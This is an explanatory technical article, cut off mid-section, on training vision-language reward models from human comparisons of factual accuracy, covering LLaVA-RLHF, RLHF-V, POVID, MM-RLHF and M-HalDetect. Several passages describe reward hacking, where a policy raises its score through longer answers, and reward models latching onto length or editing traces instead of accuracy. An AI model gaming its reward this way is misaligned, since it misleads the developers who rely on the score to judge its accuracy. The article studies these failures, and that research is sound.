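# Training and calibrating vision-language reward models on human comparisons of factual accuracy

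## What a reward model for a vision-language model does

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question, and writes text in reply. A reward model takes the image, the question and one candidate answer, and returns a single number that should be higher for better answers. To train it, developers have people compare two answers to the same question about the same image (a preference pair) and mark the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model to score the marked answer above the other. When the aim is factual accuracy, developers ask people to prefer the answer that makes fewer false claims about the image. The trained reward model's scores can be used to pick the best of several answers or to train the vision-language model further, in which case the vision-language model is called the policy.

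The method goes back to *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which adapted a training procedure for text chatbots to images. In one example of the fault it was meant to fix, a photograph shows a motorcycle parked at the side of a road with nobody on it, and the question is what gender the rider is. LLaVA, an open vision-language model of that year, answered that the rider is a woman. A version with better supervised training answered that the rider is a man. LLaVA-RLHF, the version trained against a reward model, replied that the image does not contain enough information and only shows a parked motorcycle. That answer is better but still not very good, because it goes on for several sentences about who the rider might be and never plainly states that there is no rider.

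The first two answers are hallucinations, meaning claims the image does not support. Earlier research on image captions mostly counted mentions of objects that were not in the picture. Sun and colleagues widened the term to include errors about attributes, relations and surroundings, so calling a fire hydrant's yellow cap red also counts.

### Image encoder, projection, language model

LLaVA has three parts, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joined in about the simplest way possible. The first is an image encoder called CLIP, a network that turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v$. The second is a projection matrix $W$, which converts each of those vectors to the size that the language model uses for words:

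$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The third part is the language model, Vicuna. It receives the projected vectors and the words of the question as one sequence. It then writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens.

Liu and colleagues trained this assembly in two steps, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. They first adjusted only $W$, on 595,000 images with captions, and then $W$ and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that still uses this layout, with an encoder of 1.8 billion parameters, a projector that also compresses the image sixteenfold, and a language model of 8 billion parameters. The visible change is that the model receives more image detail. It takes one view of 728 by 728 pixels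 plus several close-ups of 504 by 504, whereas LLaVA-RLHF used a single image of 256 or 336 pixels a side.

This design does not force an answer to depend on the image. The language model is trained on a very large amount of text before it sees any images, and in that text, a question about a rider is nearly always about a rider who is there. If the encoder or the projection loses a detail, the language model cannot recover it but will still produce a fluent sentence.

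### Why supervised training teaches a model to guess

Supervised training raises the probability the model assigns to each token in example answers. Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons why this produces hallucinations.

One explanation is that the training examples contain errors. By 2023, large sets of questions about images had existed for years, but most of the answers were very short, and examples of an assistant following instructions and conversing about an image were scarce. Liu and colleagues therefore had a text-only version of GPT-4 write them. GPT-4 received captions of each image and a list of objects with their coordinates, and had to write as if it were looking at the picture. Any details it added were guesses, and some were wrong in ways that an automatic filter could not catch. Sun and colleagues added about 122,000 examples built from human annotations and retrained the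 smaller LLaVA. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 76.0 to 82.7, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 77 to 47 percent. These results fit the explanation, but practice with the format may account for part of the gain, because 83,000 of the new examples were also yes-or-no questions.

The other reason is that annotators do not know what the model can make out in an image, which would be a problem even if every training example were accurate. For example, a street sign may be legible in the original photograph but a blur at 256 pixels. If an annotator writes down the name on the sign, training raises the probability of that name even though it cannot be recovered from the encoder's output. The model cannot learn to read the sign from this example, but it can learn to answer questions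 about signs with a definite, likely name. It should have learned to say that the sign is unreadable, but the annotator could read the sign and had no reason to write that.

Sun and colleagues take this second argument from a 2023 talk by John Schulman and support it with a diagram, not an experiment. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) later argued more broadly that text models keep guessing because most benchmarks give a guess a higher expected score than an admission of uncertainty. They propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored before adding new tests for hallucination. The same argument applies to reward models, because they also grade answers. If a reward model scores a confident guess above "the image does not show this", training against it will produce more guesses.

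Comparisons can discourage a model from presenting guesses as fact in a way that example answers cannot. Both answers in a pair come from the model itself, so when one states a wrong guess about the sign as fact, an annotator can mark it as worse than one that expresses uncertainty.

### The three stages of training

The procedure that uses such comparisons to train a model is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard form comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to OpenAI's text model GPT-3. The results explain why people expected RLHF to help with images. Human raters preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where an answer should use only information from the prompt, such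 as summarising, the trained models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

The first stage is supervised training of the kind just described, which produces a model that can converse about an image but also hallucinates.

In the second stage, developers collect comparisons and fit the reward model. Sun and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from their own supervised model and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. They built the reward model from the same supervised model, adding a linear layer that maps its output at the last token of the answer to one number. The Bradley-Terry training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. Starting from the supervised model saves a great deal of training, but a reward model that processes images the same way as the policy can miss the same details. In their first trials,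 it sometimes failed to detect the hallucinations it was meant to penalise.

The third stage trains the policy. It writes an answer $y$ to an image $I$ and a question $x$, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters $\phi$ so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human needs to look at these answers, which is why a few thousand comparisons can steer training on many more questions (some 72,000 in LLaVA-RLHF). The quantity to maximise is

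$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(I,x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\phi(y \mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y \mid I,x)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the policy $\pi_\phi$ gives every answer the same probability as the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ does, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained, in the second stage, on answers that the starting model wrote, so its scores for very different answers are extrapolations. With a large $\beta$ the policy hardly changes, and with a small one it can start producing answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

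### Using the score and testing it

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers to the same question and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Each answer delivered therefore requires the computation to generate N answers. For example, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) drew 16 candidates for each of 2,500 prompts.

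Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers built many of the public sets of preference pairs for DPO, and researchers later trained reward models on them.

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Random guessing would score 50 percent. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report 82.2 percent for their own reward model on the public test VL-RewardBench, and 75.0 percent for GPT-5 as the judge. Pairwise accuracy is simple, but it ignores how large the gap between the two scores is, and it may not predict how well a reward model performs in use. Li, Fan and colleagues found that the ranking of their reward models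 on benchmarks did not predict their ranking in best-of-N selection.

A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on where the test pairs come from. An in-distribution test uses pairs held out from the dataset that supplied the training pairs. An out-of-distribution test uses pairs from a dataset that other people built differently, with other models writing the answers or another method of labelling them. Both tests can contain images that the reward model has never processed, so calling the images "unseen" does not show which kind of test was used. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on each of three datasets and tested each model on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4 percent in distribution and 68.1 percent out of distribution.

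Reward hacking occurs when the reward model's score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Sun and colleagues observed this when they trained a policy against a reward model that received only the image and the text. The policy's rating on a general test of helpfulness rose from 86.3 to 93.4, while its rating on MMHal-Bench, their test for hallucinations, stayed at 1.8. They attributed this to longer answers, which scored higher without being more accurate.

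### LLaVA-RLHF and the reward models of 2026

Sun and colleagues describe LLaVA-RLHF as the first large vision-language model trained with RLHF. Its performance is long out of date. The larger version scored 60.1 percent on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning. StepFun reports 92 percent for a model of similar size, though the questions may not be exactly the same.

Reward models that output a single number are still common, and Yang and colleagues use a variant that scores all the candidate answers in one pass. Generative reward models instead write a verdict on two answers, and *MSRL* (2026) describes recent versions that write out their reasoning first. Developers also combine learned scores with direct checks. StepFun compares answers with a known solution where one exists and uses a generative reward model for open-ended questions. In *Reinforcement Learning with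 Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the judgement of a single answer into criteria, some of which a fixed program checks while a language model judges the rest.

### Two meanings of "fact-aware" and of "calibrate"

"Fact-aware" can describe the comparisons used to train a reward model or the model's input. In the first sense, people compare answers for factual accuracy, and the reward model learns from their judgements with only the image, the question and the answer as input. In the second sense, the reward model also receives facts as text, such as human-written captions of the image, which is the "factual augmentation" in the title of the LLaVA-RLHF paper. LLaVA-RLHF was fact-aware in both senses, so the two are easy to confuse. But Sun and colleagues also trained a reward model on the same 10,000 comparisons without the captions, and it was fact-aware only in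 the first sense. A reward model could also be fact-aware only in the second sense, if a developer gave it captions but trained it on comparisons that reflected only which answer people liked.

"Calibrate" is also used in two senses. Sun and colleagues write that captions calibrate the reward, meaning that the captions correct it. For example, an answer that mentions a rider should lose points if five captions describe an empty motorcycle. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss implies a probability for each pair of answers, based on the difference between their scores. It is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one answer an 80 percent chance of being preferred, that answer is preferred about 80 percent of the time. Captions might make a reward model right more often but leave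 its probabilities far too confident. A reward model that gave 50 percent to every pair, with the answers in random order, would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Because the probability depends only on the difference between scores, the loss lets the scores for each prompt shift up or down together, as Li, Fan and colleagues point out. A score of 0.8 on one image therefore need not mean the same thing as 0.8 on another.

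## How people compare two answers for factual accuracy

A reward model learns what "better" means only from its labels, and those labels depend on how developers produced the two answers and what they asked annotators to look for. We start with LLaVA-RLHF because its protocol is simple and its creators published the instructions.

### The LLaVA-RLHF protocol

Sun and colleagues excluded 60,000 of LLaVA's GPT-4-written conversations from supervised training and set aside 10,000 of those for comparisons. They removed the last answer from each of these 10,000 and had their supervised model write two new ones. The annotator saw the image, the earlier turns and the two new answers. GPT-4 wrote the earlier turns, so they could already contain a false claim.

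They sampled both answers at a temperature of 0.7, which controls how much the answers vary. The model draws each token with probability proportional to $\exp(z/T)$, where $z$ is its internal score for the token and $T$ is the temperature. If one word is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is about seven times as likely at 0.7. The answers therefore stay close to what the model usually writes but still differ in some details. Because both answers come from the same model, any consistent style among the winning answers results from the annotators' choices.

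The annotators were 28 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a five-question test. The comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each, and trial rounds brought the total to $5,000. Workers made about 540 annotations on average, but half made 278 or fewer and one made 4,006. The average implies about 15,000 annotations in all, roughly a quarter of them from that one worker. That is more than the 10,000 pairs, so the annotations presumably include trials or repeated judgements.

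### An ordered rule behind a single label

The form asked which answer had fewer hallucinations. Only if the annotator called that a tie did a second question apply, about which answer was more helpful or less incorrect. Writing $h$ for the extent of hallucination in an answer and $u$ for its helpfulness, answer A beats answer B if

$$h(A) < h(B), \quad\text{or}\quad h(A) = h(B) \ \text{and}\ u(A) > u(B)$$

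This is a lexicographic order, meaning that helpfulness matters only when both answers contain the same number of false claims. "There are people on a street" should therefore beat a rich, useful description that contains one false claim.

Under the instructions, annotators count errors about the world as well as errors about the image, and reject the answer that hallucinates "to a greater extent". This wording leaves some room for judgement. An annotator who finds one serious hallucination in one answer and two trivial ones in the other has to decide whether seriousness or number matters more.

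One of the solved examples given to workers asks what is happening in an image of a crowded shopping street. Response 1 mentions an Apple store, at least 13 people, and vehicles parked or passing by. Response 2 suggests the city may be Hong Kong and mentions a man with an umbrella. The official explanation lists two errors in Response 1 and one in Response 2. In Response 1, no vehicles are parked there, and the picture has "an Apple shop but no Apple store". In Response 2, nobody is holding an umbrella. Response 2 wins because it has fewer errors, regardless of which response is more helpful.

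I expect some annotators to reach different counts because the distinction between an Apple shop and an Apple store is hard to follow.

 Without it the count is one error each, the second question decides, and the label could go either way.

Another worked example shows a skier on a trail among trees. The question is what a beginner should be cautious about. Neither answer contains a false claim, and Response 2 wins because it is more helpful about the risks. The training data records this pair in the same way as the street pair, without noting which criterion decided the choice.

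A single score can in principle reproduce the rule. If $h$ is a whole number and $0 \le u < 1$, then $-h + u$ ranks answers correctly. But the reward model must infer from the labels alone which pairs were decided on facts. If most pairs were tied on factual accuracy, a dataset collected to measure it would mainly train the model on helpfulness. Sun and colleagues considered training a separate reward model for honesty but left it for later work.

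### A solved example with the wrong label

In a third example, the label contradicts its explanation. A white cat is lying on a black couch, and the question is how the sleeping environment benefits it. Response 1 says the cat's front paws are tucked under its chest, while Response 2 makes only general remarks about soft, snug places. Response 1 is labeled as having fewer hallucinations, but the explanation says that the paws are in front of the chest, and that Response 1 therefore contains a false claim while Response 2 does not.

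The contradiction appears in both the 2023 preprint by Sun and colleagues and the version published at the ACL conference in 2024. A diagram in the same paper uses this pair and marks the other answer as better, so the label is almost certainly wrong. This may be only a printing error, but if the workers saw the example in this form, one of their few examples of correct work had the wrong answer.

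When an annotator selects the wrong answer by mistake, a reader can catch the error if the label comes with an explanation. In the training data, a flipped label looks like any other, so the Bradley-Terry loss will push the two scores in the wrong direction. Random flips partly cancel out over many pairs, though the model then needs more data. Errors from habits that annotators share are worse because they do not cancel out. If most annotators favour the more confident answer when they are unsure, the reward model will learn to favour confidence.

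### How often annotators agree

On a held-out set, the LLaVA-RLHF annotators agreed with each other 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The reward model matched the human label on 65 percent of 500 validation pairs, which Sun and colleagues describe as near the human figure. A reward model might be able to exceed 69 percent, because two annotators can disagree when either one makes a mistake, while a perfect reward model would disagree with a label only when the annotator was wrong.

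How much room is left depends on where the disagreement comes from. Suppose that every pair is equally hard and each annotator independently picks the better answer with probability $p$. Then two annotators agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.69, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx 0.81$$

and a perfect reward model would match 81 percent of the labels. Now suppose instead that 38 percent of the pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are toss-ups. Agreement is again 69 percent ($0.38 + 0.62/2$), but this time no reward model can expect to match more than 69 percent. For mixtures of easy and hard pairs, the limit lies between these two figures. So the 65 percent could be nearly everything there was to learn, or well short of it. Collecting several judgements on each pair would help to tell these cases apart, and it would also show how confident a well-calibrated reward model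 ought to be.

### Correcting an answer

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF-V* that much of the disagreement comes from ranking itself, because long answers usually have different strengths and flaws, and annotators often cannot agree on which is better overall. Even a clear preference does not show what the right answer is. For example, if both answers misread a clock, choosing between them does not teach the model the correct time.

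They write the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer as a sum of three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Here $Y_p$ is the behaviour people want, such as being truthful. $Y_s$ is a superficial feature that correlates with the label, such as a word that occurs more often in preferred answers. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. Only $Y_p$ is worth learning. $Y_n$ slows learning, and a model that learns $Y_s$ is open to reward hacking.

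Their solution was to have annotators rewrite the false segments of an answer and leave the rest alone. The corrected text becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one. They did this for about 1,400 prompts, with answers from a model called Muffin. The corrected answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrections, or roughly one error every 24 words. Objects account for 41 percent of the corrections, positions for 20 percent and numbers for 17 percent. (M-HalDetect, another dataset, also locates errors within an answer, but by labelling its sentences.)

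Training on these corrections reduced the share of Muffin's answers with object hallucinations from 33.6 to 21.9 percent in a human evaluation. The share was 37.7 percent for LLaVA-RLHF, which used 10,000 comparisons. This result is encouraging for corrections, but the two systems also differ in their starting model and training algorithm, so it does not isolate the effect of the label type.

Apart from the facts, the two answers in an RLHF-V pair differ much less than two separately written answers would. Their styles still differ, because the preferred answer always contains some human writing while the rejected one is entirely the model's text. A reward model could therefore learn to recognise the human edits without checking them against the image.

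### Adding errors to a good answer

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) distinguishes datasets that rank existing answers from those that construct one answer from another. RLHF-V constructs the better answer. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduces POVID, which uses a correct answer as the preferred one and creates a worse version by prompting GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to insert plausible hallucinations.

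The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a second way that POVID produces rejected answers. POVID adds noise to the image until the vision-language model has trouble making it out, and then has the model write an answer. The model has to fill in what it cannot see, so its answer resembles the errors that developers want to remove.

Nobody compares the answers, so annotators cannot disagree. The label is right as long as the reference answer is accurate and the inserted claim is false. However, the way the rejected answers are made can make them recognisable. In their study of reward models on unfamiliar datasets, Li and colleagues found that the insertions in POVID pairs often add description that the question did not ask for. A reward model can then identify the rejected answer by its irrelevant detail. In the pairs made with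 a noisy image, the preferred answer is reference text and the rejected one is the model's own, so the two differ in authorship as well as accuracy.

### Ranking by an AI judge

*VLFeedback* (2024) keeps the ranking but replaces the human annotators with GPT-4V. Several models answer the same question about an image, and GPT-4V uses written templates to assess their answers on several aspects. This costs less than human annotation, which allowed a much larger dataset. On a subset, GPT-4V's preferences agreed with human annotators' preferences 76 percent of the time on average.

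That is higher than the 69 percent agreement among the LLaVA-RLHF workers, but it does not show that GPT-4V is a more reliable judge than a person. The VLFeedback answers come from models of varying quality, and a pair with a large difference in quality is easier to judge than two samples from one model. In the human evaluation by Yu and colleagues, 45.9 percent of GPT-4V's own answers contained obvious hallucinations. Judging may be easier than writing, but a judge that misreads an image can reward an answer that makes the same mistake.

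Answers from different models also differ in vocabulary, layout, level of detail and tone. If one model is usually more accurate, the reward model can learn to recognise its style. Length is the easiest such difference to measure. Li and colleagues found that the preferred answer is longer in 68 percent of RLHF-V pairs, 60 percent of VLFeedback pairs and 32 percent of POVID pairs.

### Larger human datasets and mixed criteria

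Human annotation has also grown. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 120,000 comparison pairs from about 30,000 questions, including about 4,200 on video and 2,000 on safety. More than 50 annotators worked for two months, while eight experts checked samples and sent back poor work. For image questions, the answers came from four strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ranking four answers without ties yields six pairs, so 30,000 questions can produce this many comparisons.

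Annotators graded each answer on faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, gave reasons, and then ranked the answers overall. Unlike the LLaVA-RLHF rule, the ranking combines all the criteria, so a very helpful answer with a small error can rank above a dull but accurate one. The criteria also overlap, because the top grade for faithfulness requires "useful additional details", which is a matter of helpfulness. However, the separate grades preserve information that a single label loses, and a developer who cares only about accuracy could build comparison pairs from the faithfulness grades alone.

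When answers in MM-RLHF tied, the annotator wrote a correct answer if all of them were poor, or put deliberate errors into one if several were equally good. The dataset therefore consists mostly of ranked answers but includes some constructed pairs, which can carry the same traces of editing as those in RLHF-V and POVID.

The written reasons provide a way to check the labels, which LLaVA-RLHF lacks. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that reads a critique of an answer before scoring it. When they gave it the annotators' comments on a test set of 170 pairs, it reproduced about 90 percent of the human preferences. So the reasons are mostly consistent with the rankings, although this does not show that another annotator would have given the same reasons.

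The guidelines tell annotators to check descriptions against the "true answer", so the comparisons take factual accuracy into account. But the reward model does not receive the true answer as input.

Zhang and colleagues justify the expense of human labels by citing cases where GPT-4o failed as an annotator. In one, a geometry question asks for the length of a line without giving enough information to calculate it. GPT-4o ranked a wrong answer highest, while the human annotators recognised that the question had no solution. In another, the question asks about a detail that is not in the image, and AI judges tended to choose whichever answer matched their own reading. These cases are hand-picked, but in both the AI judge rewarded the kind of guess that comparisons are meant to discourage.

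### Errors that annotators miss

Zhang and colleagues report that even skilled annotators have difficulty telling long or specialist answers apart, since the differences may be only a few small errors of perception. They give the average time for one long question as over eight minutes in one part of their paper and six in another. Few crowdworkers will spend that long on a comparison that pays 30 cents.

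People are likely to miss errors about small objects and text in images, because checking them means searching the picture or zooming in. The umbrella in the street example is easy to accept without looking for it. Text can be even harder to check, as suggested by an answer that Sun and colleagues present as an example of greater helpfulness. The photograph shows a sign welcoming visitors to Houston, Texas, and the reference answer concludes only that this is an airport in Houston. LLaVA-RLHF's answer named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and claimed that the sign gives the airport's name. Houston has more than one airport, so unless the name is visible elsewhere in the picture, the airport's name was a guess.

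Missed errors add random noise to comparisons and can also tilt them toward the more helpful answer, even when it is less accurate. Suppose answer A contains two false claims and answer B contains three, and an annotator independently notices each one with a probability of 80 percent. The annotator will count fewer errors in A 65 percent of the time, fewer in B 7 percent of the time, and the same number in both 28 percent of the time. Under the LLaVA-RLHF rule, those ties go to the more helpful answer. If B is more helpful, an annotator who follows the instructions will therefore choose it 35 percent of the time, although it is less accurate.

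## Fitting a score to the comparisons

To turn these comparisons into a score, developers have to make a model designed to write text output a number, choose which of its parts to train, and decide how a person's choice between two answers should change the answers' scores.

### Replacing the word-prediction layer

At each token, the last main layer of a language model produces a vector of a few thousand numbers, the hidden state. In a model that writes text, one more layer converts this vector into a number for every token in the vocabulary, and those numbers set the probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a much smaller layer in its place. If $h_T$ is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, the score is

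$$r_\theta(I,x,y) = w^\top h_T + b$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters that training can change.

The position matters because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The state halfway through an answer cannot reflect a false claim two sentences later. The state at the last token can reflect the image, the question and the whole answer.

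The design of the new layer seems to matter much less. Yang and colleagues compared several versions on Molmo2-4B, an open vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Using the last token's state gave an average accuracy of 64.8 percent over six benchmarks, and averaging the states of all the answer's tokens gave 64.6. A plain linear layer scored 64.0, slightly below the best small two-layer network. These small differences are not surprising, because the model does nearly all the computation that relates the answer to the image before it computes the score. Its hidden state has 2,560 numbers, so a linear layer adds only 2,561 parameters.

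### What developers train and what they freeze

Li and colleagues publish their settings in full. They started from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and replaced its word-prediction layer with a new linear layer. They froze the image encoder and trained the projection, the language model and the linear layer. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose to a peak of $10^{-5}$ over the first tenth of training and then fell along a cosine curve. They split each image into up to six sub-images and trained for one pass over the data.

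One pass through the training pairs can take very few updates. RLHF-V has 5,265 pairs, so a pass takes about 41 updates at 128 pairs per update. POVID has 16,336 pairs, so a pass takes about 64 updates at 256 pairs per update.

Freezing the encoder saves memory and keeps a small dataset from distorting its general features. But if the encoder produces nearly the same features for a red cap and an orange one, the reward model can't learn to tell them apart, no matter how many comparisons it is trained on.

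LLaVA-RLHF used a reward model with 13 billion parameters, even when the policy had 7 billion. Sun and colleagues trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a correction of rank 64 (the rank they used) has about 524,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. They needed to reduce memory use because the third stage of training has to fit four models on one GPU: the policy, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward. They did not publish the reward model's learning rate or number of training passes, and the learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ in their appendix is for PPO.

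With a 7-billion-parameter policy and no captions, replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with the 13-billion-parameter one raised the policy's helpfulness rating from 87.8 to 93.4 but left its hallucination rating unchanged.

Developers have not settled on a standard recipe. Yang and colleagues used LoRA with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and three passes. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) froze the projection as well as the encoder, and trained the language model for two passes at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The first learning rate is 200 times the second, although LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full training.

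### The Bradley-Terry loss

In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described a model of paired comparisons in which each item has a positive strength $s$, and A beats B with probability $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. An item three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins three times out of four. A reward model's score can be negative, so the strength is taken to be $e^{r}$, which gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

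where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the reward gap.

Training looks for parameters that make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of the probabilities for the individual pairs. Maximising that product is the same as minimising the average of its negative logarithm, so the loss for one pair is

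$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(I,x,y_w) - r_\theta(I,x,y_l)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Sun and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use this loss.

Its gradient shows what a single comparison does. Writing $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ for the probability the model gives to the label, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is $-(1-p)$, and so

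$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -(1-p)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_w - \nabla_\theta r_l\big)$$

Each update raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor $1-p$ makes the update large when the model scores the preferred answer below the rejected one, and small when it already scores the preferred answer well above it.

In the parked motorcycle example, if the reward model gives 2.0 to "nobody is riding it" and 0.8 to "the rider is a woman", the gap is 1.2 and the model gives the first answer a 0.77 probability of being preferred. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.77 = 0.26$ and the factor $1-p$ is 0.23. If the annotator clicked the wrong button, the gap counts as $-1.2$, the loss is 1.46, and the factor is 0.77. The wrong label therefore produces a gradient more than three times as large as the right one.

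With enough labels, these opposing pushes should settle the gap at the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers the first answer. If 77 percent of annotators would choose the first answer, for example, the gap settles at 1.2, where the many weak pushes in one direction balance the few strong pushes in the other. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and for a single label the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A large model can memorise its training pairs and become overconfident, so developers need to check its calibration separately.

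### A single score has no absolute meaning

Add any amount $c(I,x)$ to the scores of all answers to one question about one image. The gap becomes

$$\big(r_A + c\big) - \big(r_B + c\big) = r_A - r_B$$

so the probability, the loss and the gradient with respect to each score stay the same. Scores of 2.0 and 0.8 fit the labels exactly as well as scores of 102.0 and 100.8.

The size of the gap affects how likely the higher-scoring answer is to be preferred. Doubling the gap from 1.2 to 2.4 raises that probability from 0.77 to 0.92. But even a large gap only means that one answer is likely to be preferred. The pair could be an accurate answer and a false one, or an answer with two false claims and one with six.

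Best-of-N selection is unaffected, since all the candidates answer the same question. PPO's objective also still favours the same answers, because every answer to a prompt gets the same bonus. Problems arise when developers compare scores across questions, such as when they discard training examples that score below a threshold. Sun and colleagues similarly used the reward model that also receives captions to filter out 30, 50 or 70 percent of LLaVA's training data, then trained a new model on the rest. The helpfulness rating was between 81.2 and 81.8, compared with 81.0 for the original LLaVA, and the results on hallucinations hardly changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that the reward model was too weak and that filtering gives the new model no negative examples. Arbitrary differences between the scores of different questions may also have contributed.

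### Why the loss rewards any difference that predicts the label

The label only determines which answer's score gets the plus sign, and the loss has no term for agreement with the image.

A toy reward model with two features makes the consequence clear. Let $f$ measure how well an answer's claims match the image, let $s$ measure something about its wording, such as length, and let the score be $r = af + bs$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, one comparison changes the two weights by

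$$\delta a = \eta(1-p)(f_w - f_l), \qquad \delta b = \eta(1-p)(s_w - s_l)$$

These expressions have the same form. If preferred answers tend to be longer, $b$ rises, whether or not length is related to accuracy. When both answers are equally accurate and the annotator chose the more helpful one, as in the skier example given to LLaVA-RLHF's annotators, $f_w - f_l$ is zero and the comparison gives the model no information about factual accuracy.

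The features also compete, because they share the factor $1-p$, so whichever pattern the model learns first weakens the training signal for the others. Suppose the wording alone already produces a gap of 3 in favour of the preferred answer. Then $p$ is 0.95 and the factor is 0.05, a tenth of its value at a gap of zero. The pair now does little to strengthen the weight on accuracy, although checking the image would also have given the right answer. Li and colleagues argue that the model is likely to learn a pattern in the text first, because an image contains far more fine detail and is harder to learn from.

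POVID looks like a case of this. After about 64 updates, the reward model trained on POVID ranked every held-out POVID pair correctly, which is suspiciously good for a model meant to check facts against images. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded both answers in an example, the model no longer gave the correct answer the higher score. This is only one constructed example, but it is what we would expect if the model had learned to penalise irrelevant description.

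### M-HalDetect labels each part of an answer

Developers can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking annotators which parts of an answer are false. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) did so for M-HalDetect, the dataset in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. They took 4,000 images from the validation set of COCO, a public collection of photographs, so that models trained on COCO's training set could not repeat what they had memorised. InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model, generated four descriptions of each image, 16,000 in total. They used the descriptions of 3,200 images for training and the rest for testing.

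Ten annotators, who had each scored at least 85 percent in a training course, marked segments of the descriptions as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. Objects, attributes and relations counted as accurate if the image supported them and inaccurate if it did not. "Analysis" was for interpretation that nobody could check against the image, such as a remark that a street captures the vibrancy of urban life, but implausible analysis counted as inaccurate. Words that annotators left unmarked counted as accurate.

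The model that learns from these labels is a classifier, although Gunjal and colleagues also call it a reward model. They replaced InstructBLIP's final layer with one that outputs a probability for each class, trained this layer and the language model, and froze everything else. The model processes a description once, and the classifier reads the hidden state at the end of each sentence. If sentence $j$ ends at token $t_j$ and has the label $c_j$, the loss is

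$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log P_\theta\big(c_j \mid I, x, y_{\le t_j}\big)$$

A sentence counts as inaccurate if any segment in it is inaccurate or unsure.

The loss needs no second answer to compare with, so the output can be interpreted on its own. A probability of 0.9 that a sentence contains a hallucination applies to that sentence and image, and an answer can score badly even if every alternative is worse. The labels also show where the error is, but not what a description leaves out. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a model that writes nothing makes no false claims.

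With two classes, where analysis counts as accurate, the classifier labelled 79.2 percent of test sentences correctly. With three classes, which is a harder task, it labelled 71.4 percent correctly. Merging the accurate and analysis classes afterwards brought the three-class version to about the same accuracy as the two-class one. Accuracy was higher on individual segments, at 83.9 percent with two classes and 77.2 percent with three, but those versions relied on the annotators' segment boundaries, which are not available for a new answer.

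### Why two classes over-rewarded analysis

To score a whole description of $n$ sentences, Gunjal and colleagues average the negative log probability that each sentence is free of hallucination:

$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log(1-q_j)$$

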